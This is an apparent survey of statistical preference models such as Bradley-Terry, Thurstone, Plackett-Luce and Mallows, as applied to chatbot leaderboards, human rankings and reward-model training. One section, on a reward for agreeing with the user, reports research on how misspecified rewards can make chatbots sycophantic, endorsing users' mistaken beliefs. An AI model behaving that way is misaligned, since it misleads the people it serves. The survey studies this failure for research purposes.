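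Thurstone's Case III, which gives each item its own variance, can fit the pooled rates while giving a false explanation of them. Suppose A leads B by 0.60 and B leads C by 0.07, and the noise has standard deviations of 1 for A, 0.05 for B and 0.11 for C. The model then matches all three pooled win rates to within a percentage point. An analyst would conclude that A is divisive and that B and C are nearly equal, although the careful judges see equal gaps and the other judges see none.

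A spread of scores for each answer also doesn't show how one person's choices are related. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) makes this objection to reward models that predict such a spread. Suppose half of readers like formal answers and half like casual ones. Every answer then has the same spread of scores, so the spreads don't show that a reader who likes one formal answer will probably like another.

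| Remedy | Can anonymous votes on pairs identify it? | Other data that can |
|---|---|---|
| Two-group Bradley-Terry or Plackett-Luce mixture | Usually, with at least five items and precise win rates | Rankings of four or more |
| Mallows mixture | Not in general | Full rankings, or several votes from each user |
| Dispersion for each prompt | Not with two answers per prompt | Scores shared across many prompts |
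| Variance for each item | Not with two answers per prompt; for chatbots, only with further assumptions | Choices among three, or threshold labels |
| Scores for each demographic group | Only with a group label on each vote | – |

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that a mixture of several orders also predicted AI models' preferences better than a single order did. Two AI models could have similar average rankings even when some of their component orders disagreed. These results concern the AI models' own preferences, so they don't show how many groups of human readers there are.

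### Cycles

No set of scores can represent a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But random errors alone will make some judges produce cycles. A judge who votes at random on the three pairs produces a cycle 25% of the time. A judge who has a firm order but errs on each pair with probability e produces one with probability e(1 − e).

Random error could explain the cycle rates of AI judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. Independent error rates of 5%, 14% and 19% could produce these results. People who follow their usual preference 80% of the time, as the three-day repeat test suggests, would produce cycles in about 16% of triples, so a human rate below that would not be evidence of truly cyclic preferences.

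Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent. If a third of people rank the answers ABC, a third BCA and a third CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. If each person is equally likely to hold any of the six possible orders, a large group has an 8.8% chance of such a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that under this assumption the chance stays above a fixed positive level for any group of five or more judges. Real readers share some idea of quality, so the assumption probably exaggerates the risk.

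Arena votes show little sign of cycles at the top. Among the Arena models selected in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026), GPT-4 won more than half of the votes against each of the others. The raw win rates did not put all the models in a consistent order, but sampling error can easily reverse the apparent winner when two models are close.

Bradley-Terry can fail even without a cycle, because preferences that follow a consistent order can still violate the product rule. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measures the violation by adding the log-odds around triangles, which Bradley-Terry requires to sum to zero. In the opening example, the majority of the pooled judges prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, which is a consistent order, but the sum is 0.98 + 0.98 − 1.09 = 0.86. In Xing's measure, the cyclic part makes up 8% of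 the squared log-odds in that example.

Differences in how carefully people vote could therefore produce the 4.2% that Xing found on Arena, so it is not evidence that people's preferences go in circles. The excess over sampling noise remained significant when the minimum number of votes per pair was 50 or 200 instead of 100. It was largest on coding prompts, which fits the limited-attention explanation, but voters may also differ more in skill on those prompts.

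### Leaderboards for divided voters

A leaderboard can order chatbots correctly by overall popularity and still serve a divided population badly. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) compares two imaginary populations choosing among six chatbots, a to f. In one, 60% of people rank them abcdef and 40% rank them fedcba. The other has ten equal groups with different orders that all put f fourth. In both populations, each chatbot beats any later one in the alphabet by exactly 60% to 40%. A Bradley-Terry leaderboard is therefore the same for both, with a first and f last.

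In the second population, the top three chatbots always include a person's favourite, but in the first, they are the three that 40% of people like least. The win rates are also completely flat, as in the reverse-major-index model, although here the flatness comes from two opposed camps, without any noise.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a standard called local stability. For every k, no more than 1/k of users should prefer some lower-ranked chatbot to all of the top k. In the first population, 40% prefer f to the whole top three, above the 33.3% limit. Their algorithm repeatedly adds chatbots that suit the users it has not yet satisfied. It needs roughly k votes per user, ignoring logarithmic factors, and it has to choose the pairs to compare as it goes, so it can't run on existing Arena logs.

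They therefore tested it on simulated users. They took the top 20 chatbots from an Arena release and fitted a Bradley-Terry ranking for each of the 20 largest prompt categories. They used these rankings as the centres of a Mallows mixture, weighted by each category's share of votes. The ordinary Bradley-Terry leaderboard failed the stability standard for the top four and top five at φ = 0.1, and for the top five at φ = 0.5. The leaderboard met the standard at φ = 0.9, and the new rankings met it at all three values.

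The violations depend on unrealistically strong agreement within each category. With φ = 0.5, two thirds of a category's users prefer any chatbot to the one ranked just below it, and more than 99.9% prefer the first to the twentieth. With φ = 0.9, the figures are 53% and 80%, which are much closer to the narrow margins at the top of Arena. The simulation also treats each prompt category as a separate group of people, although one person may ask about both code and poetry. The simulation shows that a Bradley-Terry leaderboard can fail a large minority of users, but it is weak evidence that Arena's leaderboard does so.

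A chatbot can also serve a divided population by offering several answers to the same prompt. Cai and Zheng (2026) prove in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* that a chatbot offering k answers can guarantee a k/(k + 1) probability that a random user will prefer at least one of them to any single rival answer. For three answers, the probability is 75%. The guarantee holds even when the users are a mixture of Plackett-Luce judges, and no method can guarantee more in general.

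## Rankings of three or more answers

The Plackett-Luce, Thurstone and Mallows models make different assumptions about how a person's first choice relates to the rest of their ranking, so rankings can test assumptions that votes on pairs do not settle. Most direct comparisons of the models use rankings of puzzles, food or election candidates. The most useful data here for AI outputs are the four-way rankings from PRISM-X.

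### Puzzles and dots

Some ranking tasks have a correct answer, so people disagree because of errors rather than taste. In *Better Human Computation Through Principled Voting*, Mao, Procaccia and Chen recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to rank four sliding-tile puzzles by the number of moves from the solution, or four pictures by the number of dots. The pictures had around 200 dots each, too many to count. Each task had four levels of difficulty, with 40 sets of items per level and about 20 rankings of each set.

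Mao, Azari Soufiani and colleagues (2018), in *Capturing Variation and Uncertainty in Human Judgment*, fitted three models to these rankings by maximum likelihood: Plackett-Luce, Mallows with the Kendall distance, and a Thurstone model with a separate variance for each item. The Thurstone model came closest to the observed rates at which people placed one item above another. But four items have only six such rates, and this Thurstone model has six free parameters while Plackett-Luce has three, so it would probably have matched the rates closely even if the noise was not normal. The paper also compared the models using plots of the fitted rates and did not score them on held-out data.

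The two tasks give better evidence on whether errors become more common further down a list. Errors did become more common in the puzzle task, but the puzzles also became harder to tell apart, since 7 and 10 moves differ by a larger proportion than 13 and 16. The dot pictures avoid this problem because the fixed difference between neighbours is nearly the same percentage of the total throughout the list. At the easier levels, people ordered neighbouring pictures about equally well at the top and bottom. At the hardest level, where neighbours differed by only three dots, they did worse in the middle than at the ends. Neither result suggests that people take less care towards the bottom.

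### Steady and divisive sushi

The most widely used ranking data come from 5,000 people in Japan who each ranked the same ten kinds of sushi. Mao and colleagues fitted the same three models to these rankings, and the Thurstone model again matched the pairwise rates best. This test is more demanding because the model has only 18 free parameters to match 45 rates. With 5,000 rankings, overfitting can't explain the result.

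Fatty tuna was clearly the most popular kind and cucumber roll the least, but the order in between was much less certain. In the Thurstone fit, 69% of people put fatty tuna above tuna, which came second, but only 55% put tuna above shrimp, which came third. Plackett-Luce can describe these unequal gaps, but Mallows can't.

The variances are harder to reproduce with Plackett-Luce. Sea urchin had the largest variance and tuna roll the smallest, which makes sense because people tend to love or hate sea urchin, while few feel strongly about tuna roll. Suppose a popular item has a score of 1 and an unpopular one a score of −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. A steady item and a divisive item both have a score of 0, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 2. The divisive item beats the popular one 33% of the time and the unpopular one 67% of the time, compared with 19% and 81% for the steady item.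 No set of Plackett-Luce scores can produce these rates, because in any model with independent noise of the same size for every item, an item that does better than another against one opponent must do at least as well against every other opponent.

### What the first choice reveals about the second

The Thurstone fit above still assumes that a person's impressions of different items are independent, and Plackett-Luce also ignores what a first choice reveals about a person's taste. For example, someone who picks sea urchin first may be more likely than most people to enjoy salmon roe.

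In *Learning Rich Rankings*, Seshadri and colleagues allow for this with a context-dependent model. An item x comes next with probability proportional to

exp( Σ u_xz ),

where the sum runs over the other remaining items z, and u_xz is the effect that z's presence has on x. If each item lowers all its rivals by an amount equal to its own score, the formula reduces to Plackett-Luce. If sea urchin lowers salmon roe by more than it lowers the others, salmon roe gains most when someone picks sea urchin first. Ten kinds of sushi have 90 of these effects, which the researchers compress by giving each item a short list of numbers.

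They compared the models by five-fold cross-validation, which holds out each fifth of the data in turn. The table gives the average held-out log loss per ranking, using lists of eight numbers for the context-dependent model. Lower losses are better, but they can be compared only within a row because longer rankings have higher losses.

| Data | Plackett-Luce | Context-dependent | Mallows |
|---|---|---|---|
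| Ten kinds of sushi | 14.24 | 13.47 | 22.23 |
| Dublin North election | 8.36 | 7.59 | 11.65 |
| Dublin West election | 6.36 | 5.86 | 7.21 |
| Meath election | 8.46 | 7.56 | 11.85 |
| NASCAR races | 113.0 | 102.6 | 238.5 |
| Search-engine results | 12.2 | 9.8 | 22.5 |

Guessing at random among the 3.6 million possible rankings of ten types of sushi would give a loss of ln 10!, or 15.10. Plackett-Luce reduces this loss by 0.86 and the context-dependent model by 1.63, so Plackett-Luce captures only slightly more than half of the structure that the context-dependent model does. This shortfall appears much larger than in the accuracy tests on the same data, where a correlated Thurstone model gained only about two percentage points. On PREF-SOC, a collection of other ranking datasets, the extra flexibility did not help, and the two models had losses of 5.54 and 5.52.

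In the election data, the context-dependent model predicted first choices about as well as Plackett-Luce did, but it predicted the next few places much better. We would expect similar results for first choices, because one score per candidate is enough to describe how often each comes first on a fixed ballot. The third-placed candidate was also easier to predict than the fourth, even though more candidates were still available. Seshadri and colleagues suggest that many voters rank the candidates of one party and then stop. Uncertainty in these rankings depends on how the candidates group together, so it doesn't change steadily down the list.

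People who rank chatbot answers might also group them this way, for example by preferring all the short answers to all the long ones. But these datasets involve food, politics, races and search results, so they don't show how strong the effect is for AI outputs.

### How the fitting method handicaps Mallows

The Mallows scores in the table are too poor to be explained by the model itself. On sushi, the fitted model gave the average held-out ranking about 1,200 times less probability than random guessing would. Random guessing is a Mallows model with φ = 1, so a maximum-likelihood fit can't do worse than that on its training data. With 4,000 training rankings and one dispersion parameter, it should do hardly any worse on new data. Seshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the model did worse than random guessing when they chose the central ranking with a greedy approximation and then searched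 for the best dispersion. A poor central ranking alone wouldn't explain this, because the central ranking has no effect when φ = 1. The dispersion search or the calculation of the scores probably went wrong, so the table isn't evidence that Plackett-Luce describes people better than Mallows does.

Feng and Tang also compared the models on the sushi data, but with a different fitting method and task. They converted each ranking into top choices from selected sets of sushi, then trained the models on 4,000 people's choices and tested them on those of the other 1,000. The training choices came either from the full set of ten kinds alone, or from that set plus two sets of six. The test choices came from all pairs, or from every possible set of two or more, so the models had to predict choices from many sets that were absent from training.

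They fitted the Kendall version of Mallows with a method called Mallows smoothing. It first looks for a set of probabilities for all 3.6 million orders that reproduces the observed choices, then fits a Mallows model to those probabilities. The three training sets provide only 22 choice rates, so a huge number of sets of probabilities fit equally well. These led to different Mallows models, whose predictions ranged widely in quality.

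Feng and Tang proved that the method can find the wrong central ranking even with unlimited choices from every set of three or more items. These choices never show the order of a person's two least favourite items, because every set includes an item they prefer to both. The smoothing step can therefore put those two in either order.

Their own reverse-major-index model generally made better predictions than the other two models, partly because of a weakness in Plackett-Luce. When the training data contain only choices among all ten kinds, Plackett-Luce fits the market shares perfectly, because it has nine free weights for nine independent shares. It then assumes that the same weights govern choices from smaller sets, which is a poor assumption when some items are divisive.

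Adding groups of people to the Plackett-Luce model didn't reliably improve its predictions. One set of scores already fits those shares perfectly, so the data can't determine a second group's scores, and mixtures that fit equally well make different predictions. The reverse-major-index model has only an order and a dispersion, so one group leaves much of the data unexplained, and its predictions improved as the number of groups rose to 15. The best model with one group may therefore not be the best with several.

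The sushi data also show that the reverse-major-index model can miss a drop in an item's popularity once people's lower choices count, because it gives extra weight to the top of the ranking. Its central ranking was the same whether Feng and Tang used people's top one, two or three choices, which they took as a good sign. Sea urchin came second each time. A simple points system also put it second when only the top choice counted, but third with the top two and sixth with the top three.

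### When there are more items than data

Mallows has a clearer advantage when there are few rankings of many items. Jiang and Nicholls also fitted mixtures of Mallows and Plackett-Luce models to their lists of twelfth-century bishops. For each model, they chose the best number of groups, up to ten, and estimated how well the model would predict new lists, with higher scores meaning better predictions.

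| Period | Data | Mallows mixture | Plackett-Luce mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1131–1133 | 21 lists, 15 bishops | −72.9 (1 group) | −173.2 (4 groups) |
| 1100–1103 | 13 lists, 9 bishops | −33.9 (3 groups) | −77.5 (3 groups) |

The differences are several times the standard errors, which range from 10 to 18. But the Plackett-Luce result for 1131–1133 is surprisingly poor, at −8.2 per list. Random guessing would do about as well if the lists averaged nearly seven names, and the longest had eight. Fitting Plackett-Luce with four groups of 15 bishops takes dozens of scores, too many to estimate well from 21 short lists, while a single Mallows group needs only one order and one dispersion. The bishops were also following a social hierarchy, so their lists should contain few reversals, which suits the Mallows model. People comparing chatbot answers have no such hierarchy to follow.

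Feng and Tang found a similar pattern in purchases from a European online shop. Their data had 76 products and only 274 purchases. Plackett-Luce fitted the 220 training purchases better, but the reverse-major-index model predicted the other 54 better on average. With about three training purchases per product, the scores in a Plackett-Luce model are bound to be unstable. Adding a little artificial data to keep the scores moderate might have changed the result.

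Which model performs best in these studies therefore depends a lot on the amount of data per parameter. With thousands of rankings of ten items, an analyst can estimate scores, variances and interactions between items. With a few dozen rankings of 15 items, a less flexible model can predict better even if it is less realistic. The sushi studies also use the same 5,000 rankings, so their agreement that people violate the simple models' assumptions is weaker evidence than agreement between separate datasets would be.

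### People's rankings of four chatbots

The PRISM-X data include more than 2,000 rankings of the same four AI models, which is plenty of data per parameter. One model was an ordinary version of Llama, the second had further training on everyone's pooled ratings, the third had training on each participant's own ratings, and the fourth received a description of the participant in its prompt. Kirk and colleagues analysed the rankings in three ways, all from the Plackett-Luce family. One analysis used only the top choice, another used the full order and adjusted for technical errors, and the third fitted a standard Plackett-Luce model to trials without errors.

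In the standard model, the estimated chances of coming first were 31% for the personally trained model, 30% for the one trained on pooled ratings, 22% for the ordinary version and 17% for the prompted one. These figures imply that the top model beats the second in 51% of comparisons, the second beats the third in 58%, and the third beats the fourth in 57%. A Mallows model with a single dispersion requires these three rates to be equal, but the 95% intervals for the first two, 49–53% and 56–60%, don't overlap.

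The estimates don't show whether Plackett-Luce itself fits, but the published results contain a test. If the same weights govern every choice in a ranking, the top choices alone should give the same odds as the full rankings, apart from sampling error. Here are both sets of odds relative to the ordinary version, with 95% intervals:

| AI model | Odds from top choices | Odds from full rankings |
|---|---|---|
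| Trained on own ratings | 1.70 (1.51–1.92) | 1.40 (1.30–1.51) |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 1.60 (1.42–1.82) | 1.30 (1.20–1.41) |
| Prompted with a description | 0.80 (0.70–0.93) | 0.77 (0.71–0.83) |

For both trained models, the odds from top choices are clearly higher than those from full rankings. Each gap in log-odds is about 2.7 standard errors even if we treat the two estimates as independent, which overstates the uncertainty because the top choice is part of the full ranking. Kirk and colleagues report that the methods lead to essentially the same conclusions. The order of the four models is the same, but the odds differ.

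Other datasets are less suited to this test or need more work. The Community Alignment dataset records only which of several answers people picked as best. For a single set of answers, Plackett-Luce can match these picks exactly by adjusting each answer's score, so they can't be used to show that the model is wrong. OpenAssistant, which has human rankings of chatbot replies, and ImageReward, which has human rankings of generated images, also record the lower places. Testing the models on them would show whether the PRISM-X result also holds for individual outputs.

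### Top choices and lower places

One explanation for the gap in PRISM-X is that people choose their favourite carefully and then order the rest with less thought. But Thurstone's Case V predicts a similar gap even if people are equally careful throughout. When scores are close and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the log-odds of coming first among n items rise with the score gap at a rate of

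m_n · n / (n − 1),

where m_n is the average value of the largest of n standard normal draws. The rate is 1.13 for two items and 1.37 for four, so a choice among four is more decisive than a vote between two. With Gumbel noise, the rate is the same for any number of items.

Under normal noise, the later choices in a ranking are less decisive, because the impressions left after the strongest is removed tend to be closer together than a fresh set of three would be. Fitting Plackett-Luce to such rankings averages over the choices from four, three and two items and gives a rate of 1.06. The log-odds from top choices should therefore be about 1.37/1.06, or 1.29, times the log-odds from full rankings.

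We can do the same calculation for other models. The table compares their predictions with the multiplier that best converts the full-ranking log-odds in PRISM-X into the top-choice log-odds. Both PRISM-X figures have a standard error of roughly 0.08 if we treat the trials as independent.

| Model or data | Top-choice log-odds as a multiple of full-ranking log-odds |
|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce, best chosen first | 1.00 |
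| Mallows, Kendall distance | 1.28 |
| Thurstone, Case V | 1.29 |
| Plackett-Luce, worst discarded first | 1.63 |
| PRISM-X, all trials, adjusted for errors | 1.33 |
| PRISM-X, trials without errors | about 1.18 |

The result for all trials is very close to the Thurstone prediction. The result for trials without errors lies between the Thurstone and ordinary Plackett-Luce predictions, within two standard errors of Thurstone. This second result is less precise because the published Plackett-Luce figures have only two decimal places. Mallows predicts nearly the same multiplier as Thurstone, but its equal spacing doesn't fit these four chatbots. On this evidence, a model with scores and symmetric noise describes the rankings best.

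Fitting Plackett-Luce from the worst answer up would probably not help. The figure for all trials is about equally far from both versions of the model, and the figure for trials without errors is much closer to the version that chooses the best answer first.

These results don't prove that each person's noise is normal. If people have Gumbel noise but their tastes also differ in a roughly bell-shaped way, their pooled rankings will look more like Thurstone's model. Fading attention could also have contributed. However, less careful ordering at the bottom should have pulled the odds of the prompted model against the ordinary one towards 1, and those odds were about the same in both analyses.

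Unequal variances might explain this exception. The ordinary version came first a little less often than a single multiplier implies, which would happen if people disagreed more about its rivals than about it. Greater disagreement is plausible for the prompted model, since it combines four versions that differed in size and type of description. Case III could test this by giving each AI model its own variance, but with only four models it might just fit noise.

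A direct comparison would fit Plackett-Luce, Mallows and both Thurstone models to the same PRISM-X rankings and score them on held-out participants. The data should be split by participant because each person ranked the models up to four times. The differences in log loss would be tiny. The four chatbots are so evenly matched that Plackett-Luce lowers log loss by only about 0.07 per ranking, from 3.18 for random guessing. Allowing the top choice to be more decisive than the later ones would lower it by roughly another 0.005. Ignoring this wouldn't matter to someone who only needs the order of the four models, but it would distort predictions, based on full rankings, of how often people will pick each model as their favourite. For example, the predicted odds of people choosing the model trained on pooled ratings over the ordinary version would be 1.3 instead of 1.6.

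## What each model estimates when it is wrong

Fitting a wrong model to human judgments still gives a definite result. As votes accumulate, the estimates settle on the member of the model's family that is closest to the true probabilities. Suppose one item beats another with probability p and the model predicts q. The expected log loss is then an amount that depends only on p, plus

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

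This second part is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this split to prove that fitting the model to unlimited data recovers the true win rates whenever the model can produce them. When it can't, the fit minimizes the average divergence, weighted by each pair's share of the votes.

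Errors of the same size can add different amounts to the loss. Predicting 93% when the truth is 98% adds five times as much as predicting 60% when the truth is 65%. The estimates also depend on the model family and on which pairs are compared, so two models fitted to the same unlimited data can rank the items differently.

### Total wins and fewest disagreements

For Bradley-Terry, setting the slope of the log-likelihood to zero gives one condition for each item i:

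Σ m_ij [P_ij − σ(s_i − s_j)] = 0, with the sum over its opponents j.

Here m_ij is the pair's share of the votes and P_ij is the true win rate. The fitted model must therefore predict as many wins for each item as it actually has. If every pair comes up equally often and A's fitted score is higher than B's, the model predicts that A does better than B against every other item and beats B in more than half of their matchups. So A must also have more actual wins than B.

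The fitted scores thus rank items by total wins, the voting rule Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the condition to Zermelo and give a proof that holds for any true win rates, whether or not they fit the model.

Thurstone's Case V has no such rule. Its condition multiplies each error P_ij − Φ(z_ij) by a weight, which is the height of the bell curve at z_ij divided by Φ(z_ij)(1 − Φ(z_ij)). The weight is 1.6 for an even match and 2.4 at z = 2, so errors on one-sided pairs count more. Suppose A beats B in 58% of votes and C in 85%, while B beats C in 99%. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, A wins 71.5% of its votes and B wins 70.5%. Bradley-Terry puts A first, but Case V puts B first, because the bell curve's thin tails make A's losses to C stronger evidence against A.

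A learned curve can have flat stretches, where a higher score does not mean a higher win rate, so Yamasaki recommends ranking items by their total predicted win rate instead of by their scores.

The Mallows fit returns Kemeny's order, the one with the fewest disagreements with the rankings, even if the rankings did not come from a Mallows model. The likelihood of N rankings at total distance D from the central order is φ^D/Z^N, which is always highest when D is smallest.

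These results assume that every item can have any score or position, but a reward model computes all its scores with one set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, because of this restriction, the fitted model can score an answer below one that every annotator likes less. The proof applies to rewards that are linear in fixed features of the answers, and to a broad class of convex losses that includes those of Bradley-Terry and Case V. It does not show how often such failures occur in trained reward models.

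### Three judges against two

Suppose three judges rank three answers ABC and two rank them BCA. B has seven pairwise wins, A has six and C has two, so Borda's rule puts B first. Plackett-Luce also puts B first, with weights of about 0.53 for B, 0.32 for A and 0.15 for C. The Mallows model, with φ = 0.43, puts A first because the order ABC has the smallest total distance from the five rankings, at 4 compared with 5 for BAC and 6 for BCA.

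Neither model reproduces the judges' pairwise preferences:

| Pair | Judges | Bradley-Terry | Mallows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% | 70% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% | 70% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% | 80% |

Bradley-Terry predicts that B usually beats A, although three of the five judges prefer A. It rates B higher because all five judges prefer B to C. Case V also puts B first.

Whether B should come first depends on what the ranking is for. Two judges put A last, and none put B last. Halpern and colleagues say that Borda's rule rewards broad acceptability in this way, and they note the classic criticism that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones. Kemeny's rule always puts an answer first if it beats every other answer by majority, however strongly the minority dislikes it.

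The estimates also depend on the form of the data. When fitted to full rankings, Plackett-Luce does not always order answers by their total wins. If half the judges rank three answers BAC and half rank them CAB, every pair splits evenly, yet Plackett-Luce gives A a weight 1.41 times that of B or C. The version of the model that discards the worst answer first would put A last on the same data.

The Kemeny result requires full rankings. Suppose the five judges' 15 pairwise preferences arrive as separate, anonymous votes. Under the Mallows model, upsets are then less likely between items that are far apart in its order, so the best-fitting order no longer depends only on the number of disagreements. That order becomes BAC, which puts B and C, the pair all five judges ranked the same way, at opposite ends.

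### Which pairs people compare

When a model is wrong, showing some pairs more often can change its ranking even if nobody changes their mind. In the example with five judges, if the pair A and B gets exactly twice as many votes as each of the other two pairs, Bradley-Terry gives A and B the same score. If it gets more than twice as many, A comes first.

The link to Borda's rule holds if the two answers in each pair are drawn independently at random, although opponents drawn more often then count for more. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) points out that the link can fail when some pairs appear more often than independent draws would produce. Arena gives frequently shown pairs less weight, which should offset much of this effect.

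None of this would happen if Bradley-Terry were correct, because every pair would then be consistent with the same scores. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) proves that the estimates still converge to the true scores under very uneven sampling, as long as every pair is likely enough to be compared. An analyst can therefore test the model by refitting it with different weights on the pairs. If the scores change by more than sampling error can explain, the model is misspecified.

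Counting raw wins does not correct for uneven sampling, because an item can collect wins by facing weak opponents. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) notes that Borda and Bradley-Terry rankings can differ when some pairs are never compared, even if the Bradley-Terry model holds.

The same paper shows that the fitting method matters when the model is wrong. It studies a spectral method, which ranks items by how much time a random walk spends on each. The walk tends to move from losers to winners. Suppose 65% of judges rank ABC and 35% rank BCA. Maximum likelihood puts B first, while the spectral method puts A first. If the Bradley-Terry model held and the win rates for every pair were exact, both methods would recover the same order.

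Near-copies of an answer also change how often each kind of comparison occurs. If the five judges see four almost identical versions of B and split evenly among them, A wins an average of 3.0 of its five matchups and each version of B wins 2.9. Bradley-Terry now puts A first. Kemeny's rule already put A first, because a majority prefers A to each other answer.

Halpern and colleagues describe a proposed correction that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others. With this correction and some regularization, adding a near-copy of an answer provably has little effect on the scores, as long as people's preferences change smoothly between similar answers. But the developer has to choose how to measure similarity, and the scores depend on that choice.

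### Near-certain preferences

Preferences close to 0% or 100% make score gaps fragile. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, consider two reward models trained on the same data. Both predict that B beats C 98% of the time. The first puts A's chance of beating C at 98.01% and the second at 99.99%. The first model then implies that A and B are evenly matched, while the second implies that A beats B 99.5% of the time. (The paper gives this last figure as 96%, but its own formula yields 99.5%.)

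Xu and Kankanhalli prove that every smooth, symmetric link function that rises from 0 to 1 has this weakness. Case V is slightly more stable than Bradley-Terry in this example, because the second prediction becomes 95%. A Mallows model with one φ estimates it from all the pairs together, and is less exposed to the weakness only because it can't represent such unequal gaps.

Small samples make the problem worse. An item whose true win rate is 98% has a 13% chance of winning 100 votes in a row, and an unbeaten item has no finite score. The estimates are most fragile when two answers, A and B, are linked only through a third that is far worse than both. Direct votes between A and B would largely remove this fragility.

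Developers sometimes replace several people's votes on a pair with the majority verdict, which makes a split vote look certain. According to Halpern and colleagues, Bradley-Terry then ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win, which is known as Copeland's rule. For the five judges, this would give the order ABC, so replacing votes with majorities is enough to move A from second place to first. But every remaining label would agree with that order, so training could keep widening the score gaps without limit.

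### A reward for agreeing with the user

A misspecified reward can point in the opposite direction from a reasonable summary of the votes. Shapira and colleagues give an example of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to endorse a user's mistaken belief. A chatbot has four possible answers to a prompt containing such a belief. Two agree with the user, appearing 10% and 50% of the time, and two correct the user, appearing 30% and 10% of the time. The table shows how often annotators prefer each agreeing answer to each correcting one.

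| | Over the common correction | Over the rare correction |
|---|---|---|
| Rare agreeing answer | 41.4% | 12.6% |
| Common agreeing answer | 35.6% | 98.0% |

The average log-odds, weighted by how often the answers appear, favour agreement by 0.316, but the fitted Bradley-Terry rewards favour correction by 0.066. Swapping the two labels would reverse both preferences.

The average log-odds depend heavily on the single 98% preference, which helps explain the reversal. On average, the agreeing answers win only 48.4% of their comparisons with the corrections, and Bradley-Terry must reproduce this figure because it matches each answer's number of wins. Real preferences are also unlikely to be as inconsistent as those in the example, which form an extreme cycle. The common agreeing answer beats the rare correction 98% of the time, the rare correction beats the common correction 94% of the time,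 and the common correction beats the common agreeing answer 64% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues found the fitted rewards numerically, but they also proved a general limit on how far the reward gap can fall short of the average log-odds. If all true and predicted win rates lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the average error in comparisons between the two groups is ε, the shortfall is at most ε/(δ(1 − δ)). With win rates between 10% and 90% and an average error of two percentage points, the limit is 0.22. If the annotators' average log-odds favour agreement by more than that, the fitted reward must favour agreement too.

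Their experiments address a different question. The researchers took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief or a challenge to the chatbot's answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When they used a reward model to pick the best of several new answers, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others.

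The reward models were trained on human preferences, but the experiment did not collect human win rates for these answers, so it can't show whether the tilt came from the annotators or from the wrong noise model. Style may also explain part of the tilt, because the agreeing answers could have sounded more encouraging.

### When IIA fails in training

Training on choices among several answers can make a minority preference look like the majority's. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which 60% of people prefer one kind of answer, 40% prefer another, and everyone is indifferent between answers of the same kind. If people choose among two answers of the majority's kind and one of the minority's, the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. Fitting Luce's formula to these shares gives the minority's answer the highest reward, by ln(4/3), or 0.29. In a choice between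 one answer of each kind, the majority's answer would win 60–40.

Xu and colleagues proved a general version of this failure. Suppose the original chatbot produces the majority's kind of answer with probability ζ, and each judge picks the best of m random answers. The majority's kind gets the lower reward if its share of the population is below

(ζ − ζᵐ) / (1 − ζᵐ − (1 − ζ)ᵐ).

For m = 2 this threshold is 50%, so votes on pairs reward the right kind. For m = 4 and ζ = 0.8, it is 66%. The more often the chatbot already gives the answers most people want, the more those answers split the vote. With enough data, training would then make the chatbot give almost only the minority's kind of answer. The proof also covers the version of DPO that uses Luce's formula for several answers.

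Asking for full rankings would avoid the error in the example with three answers. If people put answers they like equally in random order, Plackett-Luce gives each of the majority's two answers twice the weight of the minority's answer. The resulting order is correct, but the weights slightly overstate the appeal of the majority's answers, since they imply that each beats the minority's answer 67% of the time instead of 60%.

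The experiment used AI judges and a single prompt, which asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly and GPT-4 more fully. GPT-4 also served as the annotators, with instructions to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. A reward model trained on 800 choices between one answer from each chatbot identified the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. When each training choice had one GPT-3.5 answer and three from GPT-4, accuracy fell below 50%. Luce's formula predicts this because the three GPT-4 answers share 70% of the choices and get about 23% each, less than the 30% for the GPT-3.5 answer. No one has measured the size of the effect among human judges.

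Some training methods fail even with votes on pairs. One method, called inclusive learning, uses the chatbot's probability of producing an answer as that answer's weight. Suppose there are ten ways to phrase the majority's answer and 100 ways to phrase the minority's. A 60–40 vote requires each majority phrasing to be 1.5 times as probable as each minority one, so the chatbot must give the majority's answer only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues suggest that this would favour long answers, which can be phrased in more ways.

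### How much value the wrong reward can lose

A reward can predict votes well and still lead to answers that people value less. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the worst case with distortion, the ratio of the highest average value users could get to the average value they actually get. They assume that each answer's value to a user lies between 0 and 1, and that each user votes by Bradley-Terry with decisiveness b, using their own scores for the answers. Because these scores differ between users, a single Bradley-Terry fit is wrong for the population as a whole.

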